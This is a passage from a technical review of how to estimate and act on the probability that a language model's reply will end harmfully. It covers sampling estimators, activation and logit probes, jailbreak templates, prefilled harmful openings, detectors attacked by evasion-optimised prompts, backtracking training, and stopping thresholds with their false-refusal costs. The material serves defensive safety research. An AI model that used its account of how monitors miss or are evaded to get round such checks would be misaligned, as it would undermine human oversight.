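3. Sort the resulting prefixes into bins according to the coordinate.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing prefixes from that bin, with chances proportional to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are finished, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

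Step 4 copies prefixes in sparsely filled bins and drops some in crowded ones. Suppose N = 100 in the two-branch example, and the coordinate separates complying openings from refusing ones. On average, two replies comply and 98 refuse. Each bin then gets 50 places, so each complying copy has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each refusing copy 0.98/50 = 0.0196. On average, 45 complying copies and 0.05 refusing ones end harmfully, which gives

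45 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.019

as it should.

#### Why any coordinate gives an unbiased estimate

The estimate would be correct on average even if the bins were random, because the sum of weight times q over all current prefixes stays the same on average at each step. Extending the prefixes doesn't change the sum on average because q has no drift. Neither does copying and dropping them. If a prefix has weight w, and its bin has n places and total weight W, the prefix receives n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is still w. The sum equals q before the first token and equals the estimate at the end.

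The coordinate does affect how much the estimate varies between runs. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance is approximately σ²/N, with

σ² = U₀ + Σ (π²/α) × H

The sum runs over every bin at every checkpoint (each point where the method sorts the prefixes). π is the probability that an ordinary reply falls in the bin, α is the share of places the bin receives, and H is the variance of q at the next checkpoint among prefixes from that bin. H is small when the prefixes in a bin have similar values of q and the next stretch of text barely changes those values. U₀ is the variance of q at the first checkpoint, which no coordinate can reduce because the method has not yet sorted any prefixes.

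Direct sampling has a variance of q(1 − q)/N, so the gain in efficiency is q(1 − q)/σ². In the two-branch example, the opening accounts for about 85% of q(1 − q), so the gain cannot exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Weighted ensemble sampling helps when a completion becomes harmful through several unlikely steps, but can do little when one token at the start almost entirely determines whether the completion will be harmful, as often happens with safety-trained models.

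#### Results on short stories

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. A classifier scored how toxic each story was, and stories above a threshold counted as harmful. For a prompt about a girl who finds a large cabinet, direct sampling put the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the new method used 14,336 stories, and the table averages 40 runs:

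| Coordinate | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Relative error | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bins | 2.14 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 1.25 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
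| Layer 4, average over tokens, then score | 1.29 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The last three coordinates are hybrids that group prefixes with similar activations early in the story and use the toxicity score from the eighth checkpoint on. The score works poorly at the start because it measures how toxic the text already is, so two harmless-looking openings get similar scores even if one is much more likely to turn toxic.

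The relative errors make the method look more accurate than it is. The reference probability was estimated from 1,048,576 stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The toxicity score's average of 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ lies inside this interval. The 4.2% error is also for an average of 40 runs, which together used more than half a million stories. Single runs with the same coordinate had a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the reference probability.

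The efficiency figures are a better guide because they depend on the spread between runs. For the same accuracy, the toxicity score needs about 5.7 times as many stories as the best hybrid, and direct sampling needs about twice as many. The hybrid's advantage over direct sampling is modest, and 40 runs are too few to measure it precisely. But the hybrid returned zero in only 2.9% of runs, whereas direct sampling with 14,336 stories would find no toxic story about 84% of the time.

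#### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, with 1,024 answers per run and five runs. The hybrid coordinate averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, a choice that had worked fairly reliably on the stories. Direct sampling of 10,000 answers provided the reference. The last two columns compare the hybrid's standard deviation between runs with the value √(q(1 − q)/1,024) for direct sampling, both in percentage points:

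| Type of request | Reference probability | Error, score only | Error, hybrid | Spread, hybrid | Spread, direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31.7% | 13.9% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 45.6% | 15.8% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 61.2% | 25.6% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The hybrid again beat the harm score, and it had smaller errors than the two other methods in the study, both of which sample from an altered distribution. But for the two more common kinds of harm, it showed no advantage over ordinary sampling. Of its disinformation answers, 2.9% were harmful, barely more than the 2.6% that direct sampling would give. For hate and harassment, 2.3% of its answers were harmful, which was below the direct rate. In the story test, the best hybrid had raised the share of toxic stories from about 1 in 80,000 to 77%.

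The hybrid had a smaller spread than direct sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, and five runs are too few to measure that difference well. Early commitment is one possible reason for the weak results, since it would leave the method little to sort. Measuring U₀ for these requests would test this explanation.

#### Changing the judge afterwards

Weighted ensemble sampling also lets researchers change the judging standard after sampling, which matters because q depends so heavily on the judge. All the text comes from the original model, so they can judge the finished answers by a new standard and reuse the answers' weights. Liu and colleagues tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The two competing methods, which had concentrated on stories above the old threshold,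 now had errors of 58% and 61%. The hybrids stayed within about 2%, and the toxicity score alone was off by 14%.

### A useful coordinate can still fail the histogram test

A coordinate can make sampling efficient even if it doesn't show how likely a particular prefix is to end harmfully. Suppose that at some checkpoint 99% of prefixes have q = 0, and the other 1% fall in a single bin, where half have a q of 0.05 and half 0.95. The average q in that bin is 0.5, and the bin fails the histogram test completely. If it gets half of the places, the mixture of values inside it adds 0.01²/0.5 × 0.2025, or about 0.00004, to σ². That is less than 1% of the corresponding figure for direct sampling, which is about 0.005. But if a system stopped every answer in this bin, half of the answers it stopped would have had only a 5% chance of ending harmfully.

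The early bins of the hybrid coordinate also have no order. A clustering algorithm groups similar activations, but it doesn't show which group is closer to harm. The bins are enough for dividing up samples, but not for measuring progress, which requires ranking prefixes.

Chemists also separate these purposes. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) deliberately uses approximate committors for efficient sampling. Leitold and colleagues studied a reaction in water and added a variable to the coordinate to describe the water's effect on the reacting molecules. This improved both the likelihood and the committor histogram, but did not make the calculated reaction rate more accurate.

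A weighted ensemble run could provide the prefixes for a proper test on text, since it already collects prefixes with similar coordinate values, including ones that direct sampling would rarely find. Researchers could draw 200 distinct prefixes from one bin according to their weights and sample 50 continuations from each, for a total of 10,000 continuations per bin. A histogram of the fraction of harmful continuations from each prefix would show whether prefixes with similar coordinate values are equally likely to lead to a harmful ending.

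## Do probes on individual tokens see commitment coming?

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway as it writes, so a probe can score a reply after every token with very little extra computation. Published accuracies for several harm probes exceed 95%, but most of these probes were trained to recognise harmful requests or passages, which is not the same as estimating the commitment probability. Probes trained to predict how a reply ends have given mixed results.

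### Three things a probe can read

A probe's score can reflect that the request is harmful, that the text so far is harmful, or that the text will end harmfully. Only a score of the last kind estimates q. The two-branch example shows how they differ:

| Point in the reply | Is the request harmful? | Is the text so far harmful? | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | Yes | No | 0.019 |
| After a refusing opening | Yes | No | 0.001 |
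| After a complying opening | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| After the first harmful passage | Yes | Yes | Close to 1 |

A probe for harmful requests has the same output in every row. The output of a probe for harmful text changes only in the last row, where the text already contains the harmful content. The complying opening raises q from 0.019 to 0.90 but changes neither probe's output.

What a probe measures depends largely on its training labels. To estimate q, researchers would sample replies from the model in the ordinary way, have a judge label each finished reply, and train the probe to predict that label from the activations at every earlier token. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the best possible score for a pattern of activations is the average q of the prefixes that produce it. These prefix labels, which Kavumba and colleagues objected to, average out correctly if the data also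 contain safe replies that begin with the same words as the harmful ones, in their natural proportions.

### Probes that read the request

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, trains a small network to predict whether a prompt is harmful from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the prompt's last token. In nearly all current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the network's score stays the same throughout the reply. Such a probe could at best estimate q before the first token of the reply, and it cannot detect a commitment jump after that.

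The last token can also be a poor place to read the request. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain prompts labelled harmful or benign, then tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to make a model comply:

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
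| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Larger probes did not reliably help. Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the prompts the probes had missed. The original request could be located in 279 of these prompts, and in all 279 the probe flagged the request but not the last token. The evidence was therefore present earlier in the prompt but lost by the end. This finding is weakened by the results on harmless XSTest prompts, every one of which also had at least one token above the threshold. A rule that flags a prompt whenever any token scores above the threshold would flag all of those harmless prompts too.

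The order of the activations was more informative. Doda fitted one statistical model to the token-by-token activations of harmful prompts and another to those of benign prompts, then flagged a prompt if the first model explained its activations better. This caught 97% to 98% of the requests in templates and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Both methods were trained and tested on prompt labels, so the results don't show whether the model would have complied.

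Hu, Wang and colleagues use a similar idea in the detector they present in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026). To find the activations that lead to a refusal, they first took 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model's processing of the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. Copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, and a weaker effect at the end of the prompt. They call this pattern a refusal trajectory. Their detector scans a block of layers and all token positions for it and keeps the strongest match.

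The detector was trained on about 5,500 prompts, excluding those marked as jailbreaks, and its threshold was set so that it flagged 10% of harmless XSTest prompts. It still flagged at least 85% of harmful requests under each of three kinds of attack on three models. Under one of these attacks on Mistral-7B, the detector caught 98.8% of harmful requests, while an ordinary linear probe caught 32.0%.

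The same results show that the detector responds to the harmful request, not to how the completion ends. It flagged 98.3% of the direct harmful requests, yet Llama-3.1-8B, without any defence, answered 96.9% of the same requests safely. At least 95.2% were therefore both flagged and answered safely. A detector of harmful requests should flag these, but its output would be a badly wrong estimate of q for nearly all of them.

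### Probes that read the text so far

The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* can run at any point in a reply. Zhang and colleagues insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, read the activations at one of them, and then remove the inserted tokens. This takes about as long as generating one more token. They trained a linear classifier on 600,000 such readings, taken every 25 tokens from texts of up to 500 tokens.

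The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate across model families on texts kept out of training. Classifiers that used the last generated token instead were consistently and substantially less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations for Llama-3.1-8B, those at the last generated token overlapped more between harmful and benign texts as the texts grew longer, while those at the inserted tokens separated more clearly. The model's activations can therefore contain a strong signal of harm that is hard to detect at the token a monitor would normally use.

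Each reading had the label of the whole text, harmful or benign. The harmful texts came from the misaligned GPT model that Zhang and colleagues also used for prefilling, which gave harmful answers to every request in their tests. The data therefore contain hardly any prefixes from which the answer to a harmful request could still have ended harmfully or benignly, so the labels are weak evidence that the probe predicts the ending. The inserted tokens also separated the two classes poorly right after the prompt and better as text accumulated, which fits a probe that responds to harmful content already written.

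The probe could have learned to recognise that GPT model's style, but other tests make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When attacks led Gemma-2-9B to write harmful replies of its own, stopping flagged replies cut the attacks' success rate from over 50% to 2%. The probe flagged only 0.4% of replies to harmless XSTest prompts. Estimating q is still difficult because the inserted tokens begin a new turn. The activations there may show that the model would refuse if it started afresh, even when it would almost certainly finish the current reply harmfully.

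*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) uses the model's own predictions as the probe. The method pauses at some tokens, appends the words "Note that this is", and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". It stops the reply if the average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability) for that continuation falls below 2.0, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to sharpen the signal, mostly on replies labelled harmful or harmless. The label concerns text that already exists, so the method supports the second reading.

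One of their printed examples shows how the signal changes with position:

| Part of the harmful reply | Loss |
|---|---|
| Introduction, before any harmful detail | 4.37 |
| Harmful instructions, three checks | 0.16, 0.07, 0.23 |
| Closing remarks | 5.29 |

The model was already complying in the introduction, so q may well have been high, but the check would have let the reply continue. In the closing remarks the loss rose again, although the harm was already written. A second example has the same shape. This explains why the timing of the checks matters so much. Averaged over three attack methods, the share of harmful prompts that ended safely was:

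| When the system checks | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 11% |
| Only after the finished reply | 41% | 84% |
| At 5% of tokens | 89% | 97% |
| At 20% of tokens | 93% | 98% |

More checks give the system more chances to test the text while the harmful passage is recent, but no warning before it begins.

### Signals that predict the ending

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, instead of activations or a trained probe. Their method, temporal logit observability, takes the ten highest logits at each step from a list of compliance words, such as "Sure", averages them, and subtracts the same average for refusal words, such as "Sorry". A positive margin means the compliance words score higher. The method uses no training labels, but they evaluated the margin against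 a judge's verdict on the finished reply, so the results bear on the third reading.

The test covered 720 replies, one from each of four models to each of 60 harmful requests under three kinds of attack. The margin before the first token predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.68 (guessing scores 0.5). The average margin over the first five tokens scored 0.77, and the time when the margin first turned negative scored 0.78.

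Most of this improvement seems to come from differences between models and attacks. When Park and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each of the 12 combinations, it averaged 0.71 before the first token, 0.72 over the first five, and 0.68 for the first negative margin. They also used greedy decoding, under which q is already 0 or 1 before the reply begins. The experiment can therefore show how early a fixed ending can be detected, but not when a model that samples its text becomes committed.

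They turned the margin into a halting rule, which replaces the reply with a refusal unless the margin turns negative within the first five tokens. Attack success fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, and the rule stopped none of the plain harmless queries. The details are less encouraging:

- The rule stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks. An extra condition on the margin before the first token cut this to 12.6%, but attack success then fell only to 22.5%.
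- Against attacks spread over several turns, the rule made no difference for any of the four models.
- For the rule to have stopped no plain harmless query, the margin must have turned negative within five tokens every time, although there was nothing to refuse. A negative margin is therefore not a specific sign of refusal.

The closest published match to a probe for q is *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models write full replies to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three language models judged each reply, and the researchers kept only the replies on which all three agreed. They then trained a probe to predict this verdict from the activations immediately after the first token. The probe selects the most informative activations in each layer, averages those that behave alike, and combines the layers.

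For Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight's F1 scores ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 across five benchmarks, and it scored highest of ten methods on four of them. Six of the other methods had access to the first ten tokens of the reply. On the HarmEval benchmark, ForeSight classified 79% of replies correctly, compared with 60% for always giving the more common verdict. The first token's activations clearly contain some information about how the reply ends.

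The results for Qwen3-8B look stronger, with 98.9% accuracy on HarmEval, but this model almost always refused. The published scores imply that the HarmEval test set had 94 replies, only one of them harmful, so always answering "safe" would have been just as accurate. Across this and two other benchmarks, the scores imply that ForeSight found 8 of 20 harmful replies, with four false alarms. Twenty harmful replies are far too few to measure its performance well.

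*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies probes to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The labels are a classifier's verdicts on the model's real answers. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.971, compared with 0.959 for a version trained on ready-made harmful and harmless texts. If a probe that learned to recognise harmful text predicts harmful answers almost as well, the test set probably has few cases in which harmful reasoning leads to a harmless answer, or the reverse.

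A fourth kind of label limits how many tokens ahead the probe must predict. *AERIC* (2026) trains part of its probe to predict whether harmful content will begin within the next H tokens, using texts in which annotators marked the onset. The other parts are trained on signs of a supportive answer and on differences between safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The limited label is close to the third reading, but it isn't q. If H is 50 and the harm begins 80 tokens later, the label is "no", even if q is 0.99. The annotated texts also came from other sources, so they do not show how the monitored model would have continued.

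In *AERIC*'s test of early warning, the probe raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 47% to 74% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. On average, it withheld 24 to 42 tokens per reply that users would otherwise have seen. *AERIC* counts these tokens whether or not the reply would have turned harmful, so these figures do not measure how far the alarm preceded the harm.

### Testing a probe against q

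All these studies compare each text with a single label. A stricter test would take prefixes from ordinary replies, sample perhaps 50 continuations from each, and compare the resulting estimates of q with the probe's scores. If the probe is calibrated, about 30% of the continuations from prefixes that score 0.3 should end harmfully.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the two-branch example, a probe that always returned 0.019 would be perfectly calibrated and useless. For any probe, the squared error against a single verdict has two parts:

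average (score − verdict)² = average (score − q)² + average q(1 − q)

The last term is error from chance, which no probe can remove. After the first token of the two-branch example, it is 0.0028. The constant probe has a total error of 0.0186, so the remaining 0.0158 is due to the probe. A single verdict per prefix gives only the total error, whereas resampling also allows an estimate of the part due to the probe. The histogram test can then show whether prefixes with equal scores have similar values of q.

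Many researchers train probes on equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, which distorts the scores. Balancing the two-branch example by outcome multiplies the odds of harm by 0.981/0.019 (about 52). An otherwise perfect probe would return 0.05 after the refusing opening, where q is 0.001, and 0.998 after the complying one, where q is 0.90. Subtracting ln 52 (about 3.9) from the log-odds corrects this if the researcher knows how often harmful endings occur in ordinary use.

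Some probe errors are visible without resampling. Since q has no drift, a good probe's average score over ordinary replies should stay the same at every position. A probe that detects harmful text would instead score near zero at first and rise as harm appeared. A good probe's scores should also obey the limit r ≤ q/c, so for a prompt with q = 0.019, they should reach 0.95 in at most 2% of replies.

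#### Prefixes with no harmful content yet

The most informative prefixes are those that a judge would call safe if the reply ended there, because a probe that tracks only the text so far can't tell which of them will lead to harm. The prefixes should also come from replies to the same prompt, so that a probe that tracks only the request gives them all the same score.

Without this second control, a request probe can score well while using nothing from the reply. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless and never lead to harm, and the other half are harmful and lead to harm 40% of the time. A probe that only recognises harmful requests then predicts the ending with an AUROC of about 0.81.

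#### Lead time

Lead time is the number of tokens between the first alarm and the first harmful sentence. It means little without the false alarm rate, since a system that raises an alarm at every harmful request has the longest possible lead time. The safe replies used to measure false alarms should therefore include refusals of harmful requests. The false alarm rate should also be measured per reply, because a probe that runs at every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

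Kavumba and colleagues found that harm often starts in the first sentence, so even a perfect probe may give little warning. In the invented nine-sentence answer, an alarm at q = 0.95 would come just before the harmful sentence, and an alarm at sentence 2 would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

#### New topics and attacks

A probe may learn the vocabulary of its training topics. Wang and colleagues checked ForeSight for this by training it on one benchmark and testing it on the other four. Its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77 to 63 for Qwen3-8B. Some loss is expected because the benchmarks differ in how often the model complies. Merrill and Srivastava trained attention features on jumps in q itself, and these also transferred only partly to new settings.

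A full test would leave out whole topics and kinds of attack during training, then repeat the calibration test on them, because a probe can rank prefixes well on a new topic and still give the wrong probabilities. If it ranks them well but scores them all too high, a small set of resampled prefixes may be enough to correct the scores.

### High accuracy on finished and prefilled text

At the end of a harmful reply, q is 1, and after hundreds of inserted harmful tokens it is usually close to 1. A probe only has to recognise the harmful content already present to classify such text. The prefixes that matter for commitment come earlier and make up a small part of most test sets.

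Suppose a test takes a reading every 25 tokens from 500-token texts, with two benign texts for every harmful one, and the harm begins just after token 50. A probe that detected nothing before that point but made no other errors would misclassify two of the 20 readings in each harmful text and still be about 97% accurate overall. The probe from Zhang and colleagues did better than this, so it probably also classified many early prefixes correctly. But it was trained on texts whose source nearly always revealed whether they would turn harmful, and a real reply to a harmful request offers no such clue.

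A probe that rarely flags safe replies can also produce mostly false alarms when harmful replies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 turns harmful and a probe flags 0.4% of safe replies, about four in five alarms will be false, even if the probe catches every harmful reply.

### Prediction and cause

A probe can predict how a completion will end without detecting what causes that ending. Suppose a model complies with requests about fraud more often than with requests about weapons. Activations that encode the topic would then help predict compliance, even if compliance depended on something else that fraud requests share. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their method as observational.

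The copying experiment by Hu and colleagues provides causal evidence, since the copied activations were enough to make the model refuse a harmless prompt. It does not show that refusals require those activations, or that changing them would alter a reply already under way. To test the second possibility, researchers could change the activations along a probe's direction at a given prefix, sample new continuations and measure how much q changes. They would need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, because disturbing a model can alter its output for unrelated reasons.

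A monitor can predict harmful endings from a signal that doesn't cause them. But if someone tries to defeat the monitor, that signal may disappear while the endings stay the same. Hu and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who optimised prompts to avoid it. The detector still flagged 84.3% of these prompts, and those that escaped had often lost their harmful meaning. This is encouraging for recognising harmful requests, but a probe for q would need a separate test, in which the attacker tries to keep the score low while the reply continues towards harm.

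## Can a completion be turned back, and when should a system step in?

A system can often turn a completion back even when q is close to 1, because whoever runs the model can interrupt the sampling, insert text or delete it. Whether to do so depends on how bad a mistaken interruption would be and how much the system would learn from the next few tokens.

### Making the model start its turn again

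Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show who is speaking. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues insert the header that opens the assistant's turn a second time, in the middle of a reply:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the system copies the reply so far and adds the header to the copy.
2. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
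3. If these tokens contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original reply goes on.

Adding the assistant header again after 500 tokens of a harmful answer raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. Without the added header, the rate was below 25% after only 100 tokens. Gemma-2-9B almost never refused at that depth on its own, but with the header it refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Less aligned models, such as DeepSeek's, recovered less. The header probably helps because safety training taught these models to refuse directly after it.

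These figures count refusals, so the whole completion is safe only if the system also withholds the 500 harmful tokens. Generating 20 lookahead tokens at every check adds 20% to the number of tokens generated when checks are 100 tokens apart, and 80% when they are 25 apart. Reading the header's activations with a probe takes much less computation, at about 25 milliseconds per check, but requires access to the model's internals.

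### Deleting what went wrong

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to abandon an unsafe response and start again. The model writes a special reset token, and the system shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model receives a harmful request and the start of an unsafe answer, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. It isn't trained to write the unsafe start itself. The second stage uses DPO to teach the model when to reset. It ranks a recovered answer above an unsafe one, and an uninterrupted safe answer above one that resets and then turns unsafe. Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its replies to harmful requests after the first stage, but in 49.9% after both.

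On 1,033 harmful requests, the model with resets gave unsafe replies 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no resets. The rates were 2.8% and 14.4% at temperature 1, and 2.6% and 85.0% when a compliant opening was inserted at the start of the reply.

A reset did not always lead to a safe answer. Under one automated attack, Llama reset in 84.5% of its replies, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. Only 15.5% of replies had no reset, so even if all of those were unsafe, at least 21.5% of all replies reset and still ended unsafe. An operator could prevent this by showing a fixed refusal after any reset.

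Many of the resets were unnecessary. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first usable token, and the system produced 12% fewer usable tokens per second. An operator can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. This lowers the token's log-odds, just as a recovery penalty raises the log-odds of a refusal. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses, but it was still below the comparison model's 5.2%, so the training had probably also made the first attempts safer.

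Starting again is wasteful if a long, useful answer contains only one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, therefore trained models to mark the bad passage, repeat it, write a replacement and carry on. When the researchers inserted harmful text into replies to 300 requests, ordinary instruction-tuned models continued unsafely in 61% to 77% of cases, while the BSAFE models did so in 5% to 6%.

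Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, removed the need to repeat the passage. Their model writes the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, which saves about 73 tokens per correction. If the system holds back a small buffer of text, it can delete the passage before the user sees it. The first training stage inserts harmful passages into good answers, so the correct place to return to is known exactly. In the second stage the model writes its own text, and a language model acting as critic determines the reward:

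| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no deletion | +1 |
| Violation deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Violation deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
| Violation left in place | −1 |

The original models gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of a set of harmful requests. That share fell to 14% to 17% after the first stage of training and to 1% to 2% after both stages. When the researchers blocked all deletions in one of the fully trained models, its share rose from 1% to 18%. When they blocked deletions only in the middle of the answer, it rose to 7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting text, and little came from better first attempts. This may be because the reward is the same for a corrected answer as for one that needed no correction.

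Each model took about 800 GPU hours to train. Scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests hardly changed, but those tests do not measure how often a model deletes harmless text on a sensitive subject. *Self-ReSET* similarly trains reasoning models to recover from unsafe passages in their own reasoning.

### The smallest change that ensures a safe ending

All these methods rely on the model having learned, or half learned, to recover. If q were known exactly, a system could guarantee a safe ending by adjusting the next-token probabilities:

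P_safe(v | prefix) = P(v | prefix) × (1 − q(prefix + v)) / (1 − q(prefix))

This is the earlier Bayes' rule formula with safe endings in place of harmful ones. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the same formula for models whose output must follow a formal grammar, with the chance of a grammatical ending in place of 1 − q. Sampling this way gives the same distribution as generating many completions and keeping only the safe ones.

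In the two-branch example, the complying opening gets a probability of 0.02 × 0.10/0.981, or about 0.002, instead of 0.02. The sampler can still produce this opening, because one in ten completions that start with it end safely. If the model writes it, the sampler allows only continuations that can still end safely.

From a prefix with commitment probability q, harmful completions become impossible and every safe one becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor, which is −ln(1 − q). Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove that any other way of always ending safely has a larger divergence. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural:

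| q at the prefix | Factor for each safe completion | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

The factor is also the average number of completions a system would have to sample from that prefix to get one safe ending. At q = 1 this number is infinite, and only deleting text can help.

Steering early changes the model least. In the two-branch example, a system that steers from the first token changes the model by an average of 0.019 nats. If it lets the model choose an opening freely and starts steering afterwards, the average is 0.02 × 2.3 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.047 nats. More generally, a delay can never lower the average, because the required change grows ever more steeply as q approaches 1, while q itself stays the same on average.

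Molecular simulation has a direct counterpart. Singh and Limmer (2024), in *Splitting probabilities as optimal controllers of rare reactive events*, show how to make a molecule react by adding a force proportional to the gradient of ln q. The resulting trajectories have the same statistics as those of molecules that react by themselves. In two test systems, one of them a dissolving cluster of particles, the two kinds of trajectory were nearly indistinguishable. For text, the ratio of values before and after a token replaces the gradient, and 1 − q replaces q because the target is the safe ending. Text doesn't need the time correction that Singh and Limmer use to make their molecule react by a deadline, because q already covers every way the completion can end.

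#### What happens when q or the judge is wrong

The guarantee depends on accurate values of q. If a probe estimates q as 0.50 after the complying opening when the true value is 0.90, the sampler gives that opening a probability of about 0.01 instead of 0.002.

The judge's errors matter more the later the system steps in. Gao's trained classifier catches 97.4% of harmful completions and wrongly flags about 16% of safe ones. Suppose a sampler accepts any completion this judge labels safe. If it started before the first token of the two-branch example, about 0.06% of its answers would be harmful. If it started after the complying opening, it would correctly accept 0.10 × 0.84 = 8.4% of completions and mistakenly accept 0.90 × 0.026 = 2.3%, so 22% of the accepted answers would be harmful.

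*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses a simpler rule that is less sensitive to small errors. The system samples several candidate tokens and accepts the first one that puts the estimated chance of a safe ending above a fixed threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the safest candidate. An error in an estimate matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. On three datasets, the share of harmless answers rose from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on each, and most of the gain remained when the researchers added random noise to the estimates.

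However, the settings for that test allowed the filter to alter 45%, 85% and 65% of answers that would have been safe anyway. The same language model also supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the results do not show how the filter would perform with an independent judge.

### The threshold for stopping

Stopping is a blunter tool than steering, but it works without a model that knows how to recover. Let c be the loss from stopping an answer that would have ended safely, and H the loss from letting a harmful answer through. If the system must decide once and for all, stopping has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and continuing has one of q × H. Stopping is better when

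q > c / (c + H)

| Harm relative to a wrongful stop (H/c) | Stop when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/19 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful stop (H = 99c), the system should stop at q = 0.01, long before the transition state at q = 1/2. Stopping 100 answers at this q would, on average, prevent one harmful answer and wrongly stop 99 harmless ones, so the harm prevented would equal the harm done. Stopping at the point of no return, q = 0.95, would be right only if a wrongful stop were 19 times as bad as a harmful answer.

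The rewards chosen by Sel, Keshava and colleagues imply a threshold of this kind. Leaving a violation instead of correcting it lowers the reward by 2, and deleting harmless text lowers it by 1.5. If corrections always succeed, the model maximizes its expected reward by deleting a passage when the probability of a violation exceeds 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. An operator who considers harm 99 times as bad as a needless deletion would have to choose different rewards.

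No experiment can determine c and H, since they express how much people mind each kind of mistake. They also depend on which action the system takes. A needless reset delays the user by about a second, which is far less bad than a needless refusal. If it is a hundredth as bad, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, and resetting too often may be a reasonable tradeoff.

### Waiting for better evidence

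The one-time rule would refuse the request in the two-branch example outright, because q starts at 0.019. But a single step will take q to either 0.001 or 0.90, and by then the right decision is much clearer. With H = 99c, the average losses are:

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 1.88c |
| Refuse before the first token | 0.98c |
| Decide after the opening | 0.10c |

Waiting for the opening before deciding reduces the expected loss almost tenfold compared with refusing at once. If the completion opens with a refusal, the system lets it continue, and the remaining risk contributes an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.001 × 99c, or 0.097c. If it opens by complying, the system stops it. Stopping is wrongful one time in ten, which adds 0.002c.

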